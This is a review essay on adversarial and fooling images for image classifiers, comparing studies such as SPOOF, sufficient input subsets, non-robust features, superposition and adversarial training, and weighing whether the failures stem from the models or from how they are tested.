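Five pixels, about 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 picture, were enough to get a confident label from VGG16 for all ten classes, while ResNet50 often needed many more. Both networks were fairly weak, with 80% accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

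The colour of the canvas mattered a lot. On blue, VGG16 gave "car" 0% confidence even with 125 altered pixels. Kumano and colleagues attribute this to the search, with good reason, because their other method did produce blue canvases that VGG16 labelled "car". That method uses the network's weights to imitate the internal features of a real photograph.

They also found that VGG16's second-to-last layer represented the dotted canvases similarly to real photographs of the same class. They suspected that the cause was max pooling, a step in many convolutional networks that keeps the strongest response in each small area and discards its exact position. On handwritten digits, a small network with max pooling was highly confident on nearly every dotted canvas. Without max pooling, the same network resisted most of the grey and white canvases but none of the black ones.

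On ImageNet, the search almost completely failed. With five altered pixels, hardly any class reached high confidence on ResNet50, and confidence was especially low for dogs and cats. Kumano and colleagues offer the same softmax explanation as Nguyen and colleagues, that dots which raise the score for "golden retriever" also raise the scores for other breeds. They also note that five pixels make up only 0.01% of an ImageNet picture. A shortage of queries was probably not the main problem, since the search used about 250,000 per class (500 candidates over 500 rounds). A much longer run did produce one grey canvas with ten altered pixels that ResNet50 labelled "centipede" with 91% confidence.

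### SPOOF

The dotted canvases described at the start of the report come from a simpler search with no limit on the number of pixels. Gupta and colleagues call it SPOOF, and it works as follows:

1. Set every value to zero, which gives a black canvas.
2. Pick a random pixel and one of its three colour channels (red, green or blue).
3. Give that channel a random value between 0 and 1.
4. Run the picture through the network. Keep the change if the confidence in the target class rises, and undo it otherwise.
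5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the queries run out.

This is a greedy hill climb: it never accepts a temporary loss, and it follows a single picture instead of a population. The canvases stay sparse because most proposals fail. With 50,000 queries for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the results were:

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median confidence | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |
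| Mean confidence | 75.42% | 79.53% | 99.41% |
| Classes counted as fooled | 89.12% | 96.04% | 100% |
| Pixels changed, median | 2.35% | 1.25% | 3.62% |
| The same, out of 50,176 pixels | about 1,180 | about 630 | about 1,820 |

The last row assumes that the percentages refer to pixels at 224 by 224, as the paper's definition says. They may instead refer to colour-channel values, because the counter in the published algorithm goes up by one for every accepted change to a channel. In that case, the counts are about 3,540, 1,880 and 5,450 of the 150,528 values, and nearly nine-tenths or more of the canvas still stays black.

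The medians make the attack look more uniform than it was. On AlexNet, half the classes scored 96.85% or more, so a mean of 75.42% implies the other half averaged only 51–54%. On ResNet-50, the lower half averaged about 60%. These are still very high confidences for a nearly empty picture, but "98% confidence" describes a typical class on ResNet-50, not every class. On ViT-B/16, the mean and median are almost equal, so that figure comes close to holding for every class.

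ViT-B/16 was also the quickest to fool, with a median of 95% after 13,700 queries. Because it has no max pooling layers, this result is evidence against max pooling as the main cause. Max pooling may still have made Kumano and colleagues' small convolutional networks easier to fool.

SPOOF was not always the strongest search for a given number of queries. On AlexNet, extended static did better, with a median confidence of 99.91% and a mean of 93.76%. The two were about equal on ViT-B/16, and SPOOF was clearly ahead on ResNet-50. SPOOF's main advantage is that it reaches similar confidence while leaving nearly all of the canvas blank. Its results don't contradict the five-pixel failure on ImageNet, because SPOOF changed over a hundred times as many pixels on the same type of network.

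High-confidence canvases also seem to be common, since the search found them without trying most of the possible changes. Its 50,000 random picks reached only about 28% of the 150,528 channel values, and it nearly always tried a single random value for each one it reached. On handwritten digits, the search reached 99.68% confidence by changing about 165 of the 784 pixels (21.08%).

Gupta and colleagues also compared starting canvases and found that black worked best, white was somewhat slower, and random pixels were worst. A plausible reason is that a new dot stands out on a plain background but not among thousands of random pixels. With the random canvas, ResNet-50 was the most resistant model and ViT-B/16 the least.

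### Chosen dots and random dots

SPOOF proposes dots at random but keeps only those that raise the network's confidence in the target label when added, rejecting roughly nine in ten or more. The finished canvas holds hundreds or thousands of these selected dots, so it doesn't show that networks detect objects in random noise. Testing that would require scattering the same number of dots without looking at the network's score.

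Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, ran that control on a different kind of network. CLIP turns both pictures and captions into lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity between two lists measures how well a picture matches a caption. The researchers started from a white canvas and kept each random change that raised the similarity to a caption such as "a photo of a irish water spaniel". The average similarities for the ImageNet classes were:

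| Picture | Similarity to the target caption | Target ranked first of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank white canvas | 0.176 | |
| Same number of random edits | 0.138 | 0.1% |
| Selected edits | 0.331 | 94.1% |
| Real photographs of the class | 0.267 | |

Random edits did no better than guessing, and they matched the caption less well than the blank canvas did. The selected edits changed only 0.29% of the channel values, about 440 of them, and matched the caption better than real photographs did. So the effect here comes from selecting the edits. The same is probably true of SPOOF, although its networks are different and nobody has reported a random-edit control for them.

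This experiment also shows that high scores on nearly blank pictures don't depend on softmax, although softmax may still inflate them in ordinary classifiers. Cosine similarity doesn't pass through softmax, so the spaniel score can't rise merely because the scores for other captions fall. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues also added 1,000 of the canvases, one per class, to 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and searched the collection by caption. For 32.1% of the captions, the top result was the canvas made for that caption.

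The canvases were fragile, however. Ordinary JPEG compression cut the share for which the network ranked the target first from 93.8% to 14.1%, and cropping to the central 90% cut it to 4.7%. The canvases also rarely worked on other networks. A version of CLIP that divides pictures into larger patches ranked the target first for only 1.1% of them. Nguyen and colleagues' patterns transferred far better between networks, which fits the idea that the patterns contain features several networks have learned, while the dots exploit details of one network. Some sparse images do transfer, though. In Kumano and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, 45% of the five-pixel images that fooled ResNet50 with at least 90% confidence did the same to VGG16.

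Gupta and colleagues showed none of their canvases to human viewers, so "unrecognizable" is their own judgement. Few readers would dispute it when a black canvas with a few hundred coloured dots is labelled "safety pin", but it is less secure for some of the other classes they display. The ten classes in their supplement include chainlink fence, maze, quilt, shower curtain, tile roof and velvet, which are largely textures or repeated patterns. An almost black picture is not an absurd match for velvet, and GoogLeNet gave that label to a plain black image with no dots.

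Still, the choice of examples affects only readers' impression of the pictures, because the medians and means cover all 1,000 classes. On ViT-B/16, the search succeeded for every class, including more than a hundred dog breeds, and a resemblance to dark cloth can't explain its success on those breeds.

The choice of networks is a more serious limit. All three are standard models that were at least five years old when the study appeared, and none was trained to resist attacks. Gupta and colleagues call ViT-B/16 "arguably the current state-of-the-art classifier", which was hard to defend by 2025. The newest of the three was the easiest to fool, but three networks with such different designs can't establish a trend. The later study used DINOv3, a much more recent network trained without captions. The share of canvases for which the network ranked the target first fell from 96.5% with the smallest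 version to 72.5% with the largest, so size may help somewhat, but it didn't solve the problem.

### Removing pixels from a photograph

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) started with a real photograph and removed as many pixels as they could while the network stayed confident. They call the remaining pixels a sufficient input subset, a minimal set that keeps the confidence above a chosen threshold when the average colour replaces all other pixels. When such a subset contains nothing that people find meaningful, they say the network overinterprets its input.

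On CIFAR-10, the procedure tries masking each remaining pixel, removes the one whose removal lowers the confidence least, and repeats. ImageNet pictures have too many pixels for this, so the procedure instead uses the gradient to choose a batch of pixels to remove at each step, which is faster but may leave more pixels than necessary.

On average, CIFAR-10 networks needed less than 5% of an image's pixels, or at most 51 of 1,024, to stay at 99% confidence. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.14% of the pixels to stay at 90%. Many of the pixels in these subsets lay outside the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

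The finished pictures resemble SPOOF's, with scattered pixels on a plain background. But every visible pixel comes from a real photograph, and the label is usually correct. The complaint is that the network is confident even when a person could not recognise any evidence for the label.

To compare networks, Carter and colleagues kept exactly 5% of the pixels in every CIFAR-10 picture. The table gives accuracy on the test set:

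| Training pictures | Test pictures | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.52% | 95.17% | 93.69% |
| Full | Selected 5% | 92.48% | 94.76% | 93.27% |
| Full | Random 5% | 9.98% | 10.08% | 10.02% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.49% | 94.96% | 92.60% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.25% | 51.27% | 53.66% |

The result in the second row, like SPOOF's, comes largely from how the pixels were selected. The procedure kept the pixels that best preserved the network's own label, so the network was almost bound to repeat that label and be about as accurate as it was on the full pictures. It was even slightly more confident on the subsets, by one to four percentage points. With random pixels, the same networks did no better than guessing among ten classes.

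The fourth row is meant to answer this objection. Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected pixels, and these were almost as accurate as networks trained on full pictures. On ImageNet, networks trained on 10% of each picture reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.45% for the original. The researchers conclude that the sparse pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset, which any network could learn to use.

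This argument has a problem, because the positions of the kept pixels may themselves reveal the label. Suppose the first network kept pixels near the top for every plane and near the bottom for every ship. A new network could then tell planes from ships by position alone, even if the colours carried no information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask can leak the class in this way and strongly distort tests that remove pixels. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses a test designed to reduce such leakage. Neither paper examines Carter and colleagues' experiment, so leakage is only a possible explanation of their result.

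One of Carter and colleagues' results fits the leakage explanation well. The pixel subsets chosen by one ResNet18 gave 94.8% accuracy on that network, but only 25.8% on another ResNet18 trained on the same full pictures, 29.2% on ResNet20 and 27.5% on VGG16. If the kept pixels held strong evidence that networks normally use, the other networks should have done much better. A network trained on the subsets could learn what the pixels' positions indicate about the class. Carter and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the dataset contains many different sufficient patterns and each network learns to rely on its own. Training on pictures with the same masks but a single colour for every kept pixel would help to distinguish the two explanations.

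Some evidence suggests that reliance on a few pixels matters in practice. The subsets were larger for correctly labelled pictures than for mislabelled ones. When the researchers randomly blanked a fifth of the pixels during both training and testing, the networks' subsets grew. Their accuracy rose by about five or six points on pictures with blur, noise and similar damage, but fell by one to three points on clean pictures. But the subsets of a network trained to resist attacks still looked meaningless.

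Carter and colleagues also asked four people to label 100 CIFAR-10 pictures at three levels of masking, choosing from the same ten classes. With 5% of the pixels visible, their accuracy averaged 19.2%, compared with 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for people who see the full picture. Four people is a very small sample, and they had no practice with masked pictures. Comparing their score with the networks' 93–95% is also unfair, because each network was tested on pixels selected to suit it. Networks that had no part in the selection are a fairer comparison, and they scored 26–29%, much closer to the human score.

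## The view that the failures are defects of the model

Researchers who blame the model look for the cause in the function that the network learned, because that function produces the logits. Having to pick a label from a fixed list doesn't explain why an invisible change raises the "gibbon" logit above the "panda" logit, or why one logit is so much higher than the 999 others on a nearly empty picture. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a fake front, because they work well on natural pictures but fail on others.

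The case rests on several arguments. They are compatible with one another, and each explains some failures better than others.

### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues blame linearity. Suppose an attack on a linear classifier moves each of n input values by ε, always in the direction that raises the weighted sum. If the weights have an average size of m, the sum rises by

$$\Delta = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

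The change in the score grows with the number of pixel values in the picture, but the change a viewer might notice, ε, stays the same.

If every weight for an ImageNet input has a size of 0.01 and ε is 0.007, as for the panda, changing each of the 150,528 values adds only 0.00007 to the score, but together the changes add about 10.5. That is enough to turn a tie between two classes into more than 99.99% confidence in one of them. If the changes had random signs, most of them would cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.00007 × √150,528, or 0.03. Choosing the signs therefore makes the change nearly 400 times as effective. With only four values, it would make the change twice as effective.

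Designers build modern networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, although the networks as a whole are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that this near-linearity also makes the networks easy to attack.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes these errors to networks behaving too much like linear classifiers. In one test, a handwritten digit was moved along the attack direction. The logits changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels stayed the same over a wide range of sizes of change, whereas isolated pockets of error would have made the labels flicker. The paper also predicts that different networks will make similar mistakes, since each should resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled a digit altered to fool the deep network, they chose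 the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the deep network and an RBF network, which responds only near particular points.

The argument extends to fooling images, because a linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data. Small fooling images can be made without a long search. Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise and took one gradient step towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class. This succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks.

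The main objection to the linear explanation is that real networks are too nonlinear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* reports that a picture and its attacked version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and concludes that this falsifies the explanation. The finding does refute the claim that the network is strictly linear between the two pictures. But the adding-up argument doesn't require strict linearity, because a score's slope can change many times while the score still rises steadily. A more serious gap is that linearity doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond so strongly to faint patterns.

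### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks respond to faint patterns because the patterns help them to classify pictures. They define a feature f as any function that turns a picture into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

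$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if it still tends to agree after the worst change δ that the perturbation budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets only the first condition. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor ears or tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

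Their main experiment tests whether attacks exploit such features:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the picture slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Store the altered picture with the label "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, then train a new network on the result in the ordinary way.
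5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second should learn nothing useful about real cats. In fact, it learned a good deal:

| Training set | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unaltered Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
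| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10. (Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.)

The last row is the most convincing. In that row, every dog might be labeled "cat", so a network could do well in training by learning that dog shapes mean "cat", which would hurt it on the real test. The network still got 43.7% right, more than four times the guessing rate, so it must have learned something about cats from the alterations.

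This row also helps to answer the objection that an attack may add faint traces of ordinary, visible cat features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh, who measured this leakage and found that it could account for only a small amount of accuracy when the new classes were random. With fixed new classes, the visible features point strongly to the wrong answer.

In a second experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented the two similarly. A new network trained on the altered pictures with ordinary training resisted attacks fairly well. When they used an ordinary network to make the pictures, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training procedure was the same, so the difference came from the features in the data.

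*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that these features are truly useful. Networks trained on labels extracted them, so they may be useful only to such networks. Some attacks also work without them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbed images from which a new network could not learn to classify real pictures. Classifiers' failures on those images look more like plain errors.

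Even if the argument is right, "defect" may be the wrong word. Ilyas and colleagues call the vulnerability a human-centred phenomenon, because the patterns do predict the labels and the network's training rewarded using them. Nothing in that training made the network favour the features that people use, so the task it learned was slightly different from the one people had in mind. This weakens the charge that networks learn the wrong things, but it gives little support to those who blame the label list, because "dog" was on the list and the network still answered "cat".

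### Confidence far from the training data

Linearity and non-robust features are a better explanation for a classifier changing its label than for its near-certainty about an almost blank picture. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove a theorem about confidence in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within region l, the logits follow a linear rule, f(x) = V^l x + a^l, with one row of the matrix V^l for each class. Suppose that no region's matrix has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x, and for any small number η above zero, there is a factor α and a class k such that

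$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} \ge 1 - \eta$$

As α grows, the confidence approaches 100%.

Multiplying every value in a picture by an increasing factor α moves the input away from black in a straight line. There are finitely many regions, and a straight line cannot re-enter one it has left, so the line eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the fastest-growing logit's lead over the others increases without limit.

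For example, let three logits be 0.3α, 0.2α + 1 and 0.1α. At α = 10, the first two classes each get 46.8%. The first class rises to 98.2% at α = 50 and 99.99% at α = 100, even though the picture has not become any more like that class.

Pixel values stop at 1, so images can't keep getting brighter, and Hein and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. They tested the idea on random noise, multiplying its pixel values until a network reached 99.9% confidence in any class, then clipping them back into the valid range. On CIFAR-10, the median multiplier was 8.1, and 99.9% of the clipped images still got a confidence above 95%. On three other datasets, that share was between 98.7% and 99.9%.

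At a factor of 8.1, clipping turns about two-thirds of the pixels pure white and leaves the rest in scattered colours. That is not far from the dotted canvases, although nobody selected the dots. (It is an easier target than SPOOF's, however, because any class counts.)

Hein and colleagues then changed the training. One new network also saw noise pictures, with a penalty for confidence in any class. Another saw noise that an attack had altered to raise its confidence, with the same penalty. The table gives the average top confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks:

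| Input | Ordinary training | Noise added | Attacked noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Photographed house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Attacked noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

All three networks had the same ten labels, softmax and forced choice, yet confidence on attacked noise fell from 100% to 11.2%, close to the 10% minimum for the top label out of ten. Errors on ordinary test pictures did not increase. This is the best evidence in the dispute that a fixed list of labels doesn't force a network to be confident about nonsense.

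The remedy is narrow, though. It made no difference to confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which mostly show objects outside the ten classes. The test noise was also the same kind as the training noise. The house-number network still gave half of the scaled and clipped noise pictures confidence above 95%.

The theorem also doesn't cover ViT-B/16, the network that SPOOF fooled most easily, because it isn't a ReLU network, so something else must explain its confidence. Softmax alone can't, since Hein and colleagues prove that an RBF network with a softmax output approaches equal confidence in every class far from its training data.

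### Nearby errors and errors in noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) links attacks to mistakes on randomly corrupted pictures. It does so in response to the common objection that attackers search until they find an input nobody would ever meet.

Take a correctly labelled picture and suppose that the boundary with the nearest wrong class is flat and lies at distance d. Add random noise to every value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across, and that part is a single normal variable with the same standard deviation σ. If Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t, the error rate μ is

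$$\mu = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1 - \mu)$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23.

The nearest error is at a distance of 0.23, while the typical length of the noise on a 224 by 224 colour picture is σ√n = 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. The nearest error is therefore almost 170 times closer to the original than a typical noisy picture is. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the 150,528 values, alters each value by about 0.15 of one brightness level, which is invisible.

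Even if noise caused an error only once in a million tries, the boundary would still be just 0.48 away. A nearby boundary in a space with so many dimensions would also produce the earlier ResNet50 results, in which a gradient attack fooled the network on most pictures while thousands of larger random changes almost never did.

The objection that attacks find freak inputs is therefore only partly right. Random noise will almost never produce the exact image that an attack finds. But that image can be the point nearest to the original in a huge region of images that the model misclassifies, and ordinary noise sometimes produces other images in the same region.

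Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary prediction on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each picture, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and used a gradient attack to estimate the distance to the nearest error. For most pictures, the estimated distance was close to the prediction. In one ImageNet example, adding noise with σ = 0.08 to a picture of a panda caused it to be classified as a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189.

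They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape and therefore for any classifier design. If a classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy versions of a picture, with μ below one half, then at least half of them lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. At σ = 0.1, a classifier would need an error rate below about 3 in 10 million to keep most noisy pictures at least 0.5 away from any error. The theorem limits distances from the noisy pictures, not from the clean original.

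There are exceptions to the link between noise and attacks. An untargeted attack on the same panda image produced the label "indri" (a kind of lemur) at a distance of only 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle. Mądry and colleagues' hardened network for handwritten digits resisted small attacks but did no better on noisy images. Training against attacks or noise also made some other failures worse. Under the most severe loss of contrast, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 85.7% accurate and an adversarially trained one was 55.3% accurate.

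Still, some failures occur without anyone searching for them. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on very noisy pictures and got 57% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 10% on JPEG-compressed versions of the pictures, although people could hardly see the difference. The network labeled one picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% confidence afterward.

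The derivation doesn't apply to fooling images, because it starts from a picture with a correct label. In the CLIP experiment, random dots almost never produced the chosen caption, so an argument about ordinary noise can't show that dotted canvases that produce it are common.

### Crowded representations

In two recent lines of work, researchers look for a cause inside the network. The better supported one concerns superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles to one another, so activating one feature slightly activates others. On natural pictures few features are active at once, so this interference stays small. But an attack can activate many features together so that their small effects on one class add up, much as small pixel changes do in the linearity argument.

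Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in a simple network where they could recompute the true class after every change. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched the predicted ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. Adding classes while keeping the layer the same size made the network less robust, so in this toy setting, at least, a longer label list weakens the model itself.

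The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. When Stevinson and colleagues reduced the last layer of a CIFAR-10 transformer to two dimensions, the predicted interference correlated at 0.89 with the attack's actual effect on the other classes. With ten dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was only 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it, which seems right.

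Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, report that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy networks. They found indirect signs of the same effect in ResNet18, but they could not change superposition in a real network to test whether this affected its robustness, so their evidence does not fully support the claim in their title.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, connect perturbed images with fooling images. They study all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample these inputs for "cat", they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence passes 90%. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class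 varied along roughly 10 by the same measure. If confident "cat" inputs fill nearly the whole space, some of them must lie close to any picture, including a photograph of a dog.

Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the measured dimension was lower. The measurement has problems, however. Each sample starts as noise, which already varies in every dimension, so the high figure mostly shows that a confident "cat" lies close to almost any noise picture. People would also accept a cat photograph with a little noise in any direction, so natural photographs alone understate the range of pictures that people call cats. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident even on photographs they label correctly, so a 90% threshold is harder for them to reach. The result supports the view that fooling images come from a defect in the model, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

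### What adversarial training changes

If the test alone produced the failures, changing the model should make little difference as long as the label list and the attack stay the same. Adversarial training changes only the model. It looks for weights θ that do well on the worst picture within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)\right]$$

In early work on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images altered by their one-step attack, which cut its error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random changes of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, so the improvement came from the specific changes the attack chose and not from extra variety. However, when the network trained on attacked images made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

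Results have improved greatly since then. The first row below comes from Salvatore and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 record from Bunzel, and the ImageNet figures from Reznik and colleagues. All figures for attacked images were measured using AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget.

| Network | Dataset and budget | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% |
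| Mądry and colleagues' network, 2017 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.3% | 44.04% |
| Most robust network listed in 2026 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| Hardened ResNet-101 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| Hardened ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| Hardened ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Hardened Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

(The ImageNet figures come from a sample of 1,000 pictures, so each could be off by about three points.)

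On CIFAR-10, networks with the same ten labels and no option to decline to answer range from 0% to 75.28% accuracy on perturbed images. This is very strong evidence that most of the failure on these images depends on the model. It doesn't show which explanation of the failure is right, since adversarial training could work by making a network's scores change less sharply as the image changes or by discouraging the use of non-robust features.

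Networks hardened against altered images tend to be less accurate on unaltered ones. Bunzel compared the hardened networks in the RobustBench ranking with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and found that their accuracy on unaltered images was on average 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts a loss of this kind, because a network that ignores non-robust features gives up real information about the labels. A superposition account also predicts it, because less overlap between features leaves room for fewer of them.

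Part of the remaining shortfall may come from the test. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90%, partly because some attacked pictures also fool people. If 90% is close to the practical limit, better models could gain about 15 of the 25 points still missing on CIFAR-10.

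Their own experiments used visible changes, such as overlaid geometric patterns, added objects and artistic versions of the same subject. Across 36 networks tested on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of about 13 points in the attacks' success rate, and a tenfold increase in training data with a drop of about 3. The best network, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of the pictures it had originally labelled correctly, compared with an average of 34.3% for networks with ordinary supervised training. Larger networks also tended to have more training data, so the separate effects of size and data are uncertain.

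Adversarial training provides much weaker evidence about fooling images. It teaches a network to keep the right label on images close to real photographs, a different task from having low confidence on a blank canvas. Reznik and colleagues also find that robust networks still don't categorise pictures as people do. Running SPOOF on the hardened ViT-B/16 would be an easy way to test whether the failures on the dotted canvases and the altered panda have the same cause.

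## The view that the test produces much of the failure

Critics of these tests accept the reported labels and percentages but dispute what these results show about the networks. They argue that a classifier that must choose from a fixed list of labels has no way to answer "it only looks like a bagel", that many wrong labels are near misses on a list full of similar classes, and that the answer scored as correct is sometimes wrong. These claims concern different failures, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

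### Looking like a bagel

One of Nguyen and colleagues' evolved patterns is a round golden blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel". Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that people distinguish between looking like something and being it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier can't express this difference because it has to pick the label that fits best, and the blob does look more like a bagel than a baseball or a roof. When people had to choose from similar lists, they also tended to pick the network's label.

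*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) bases a general argument on the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Psychologists separate the two because a creature can know more than its behaviour shows. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so the dropping may only reflect poor motor control. A fixed label set could hide a classifier's knowledge in a similar way. A person shown a pattern of black, white and grey bars can describe the bars, while AlexNet can only report the best-fitting label from its set, which for one such pattern was "crossword puzzle".

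The evidence on whether networks have this kind of hidden knowledge is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' example, the network's logits held information about an unfamiliar picture that softmax discarded. But in Kumano and colleagues' tests, VGG16 represented dotted canvases internally much as it did real photographs of the same class. A network like that probably couldn't answer "looks like a plane but isn't one" even if that were one of the available labels.

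The usual objection is that being forced to pick a label doesn't force a network to be 99% confident in it. Firestone's answer is that AlexNet is confident only that "crossword puzzle" is the best label available. This is a better answer than it may seem. Suppose that all K classes are equally common, and let P(x | k) be the probability of picture x among pictures of class k. Someone who knows that x belongs to one of the classes should then give class k the probability

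$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(x \mid j)}$$

Only the ratios between the terms matter. If x has a probability of 10⁻¹² among pictures of bagels and the other 999 terms add up to 10⁻¹⁴, the correct probability for "bagel" is 99%, even though x would be a very unusual picture of a bagel.

High confidence on a meaningless picture isn't necessarily a mistake if the picture can be presumed to show something on the list. But 99% confidence requires evidence that favours one class over all the others combined by 99 to 1, and a vague resemblance rarely provides that. Even for the golden blob, AlexNet's second choice was "pretzel", which is also golden and curved. It is hard to see what in one of Gupta and colleagues' nearly black canvases could justify the 11.5-logit lead that "safety pin" needs to reach 99% when its rivals all score equally.

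Hein and colleagues give the most direct reply. Their network kept its ten labels and softmax but learned to give low confidence to noise that had been altered to raise its confidence. The 99% confidence therefore depends on what a network has learned.

Zhou and Firestone also suggest that softmax could produce high confidence from people's answers if each answer counted as a vote, but the result depends on how one scales the votes. Suppose 160 people choose among eight options, with 48 votes for the most popular and 16 for each of the others. Softmax gives the winner practically 100% when applied to the vote counts, but 14.9% when applied to the vote shares, 0.3 and 0.1. The votes provide no reason to prefer either scale. A network's logits, by contrast, have a meaningful scale because training penalises confident mistakes on real photographs.

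The altered panda needs a different defence, since "panda" was on the list of labels. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could see a gibbon in it even if they had to choose a label, but they attribute this to the limits of human eyesight, not to a difference in how people and networks classify objects. Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool networks that received them through a model of the retina. The changes that made the networks label a cat as a dog also looked doglike to people.

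People ignore the change to the panda image because their eyesight is too poor to detect it, which is a good reason not to treat the example as proof that people and networks have entirely different concepts. But this doesn't make "gibbon" a reasonable answer, because it doesn't explain why such a small change should outweigh everything else in the picture.

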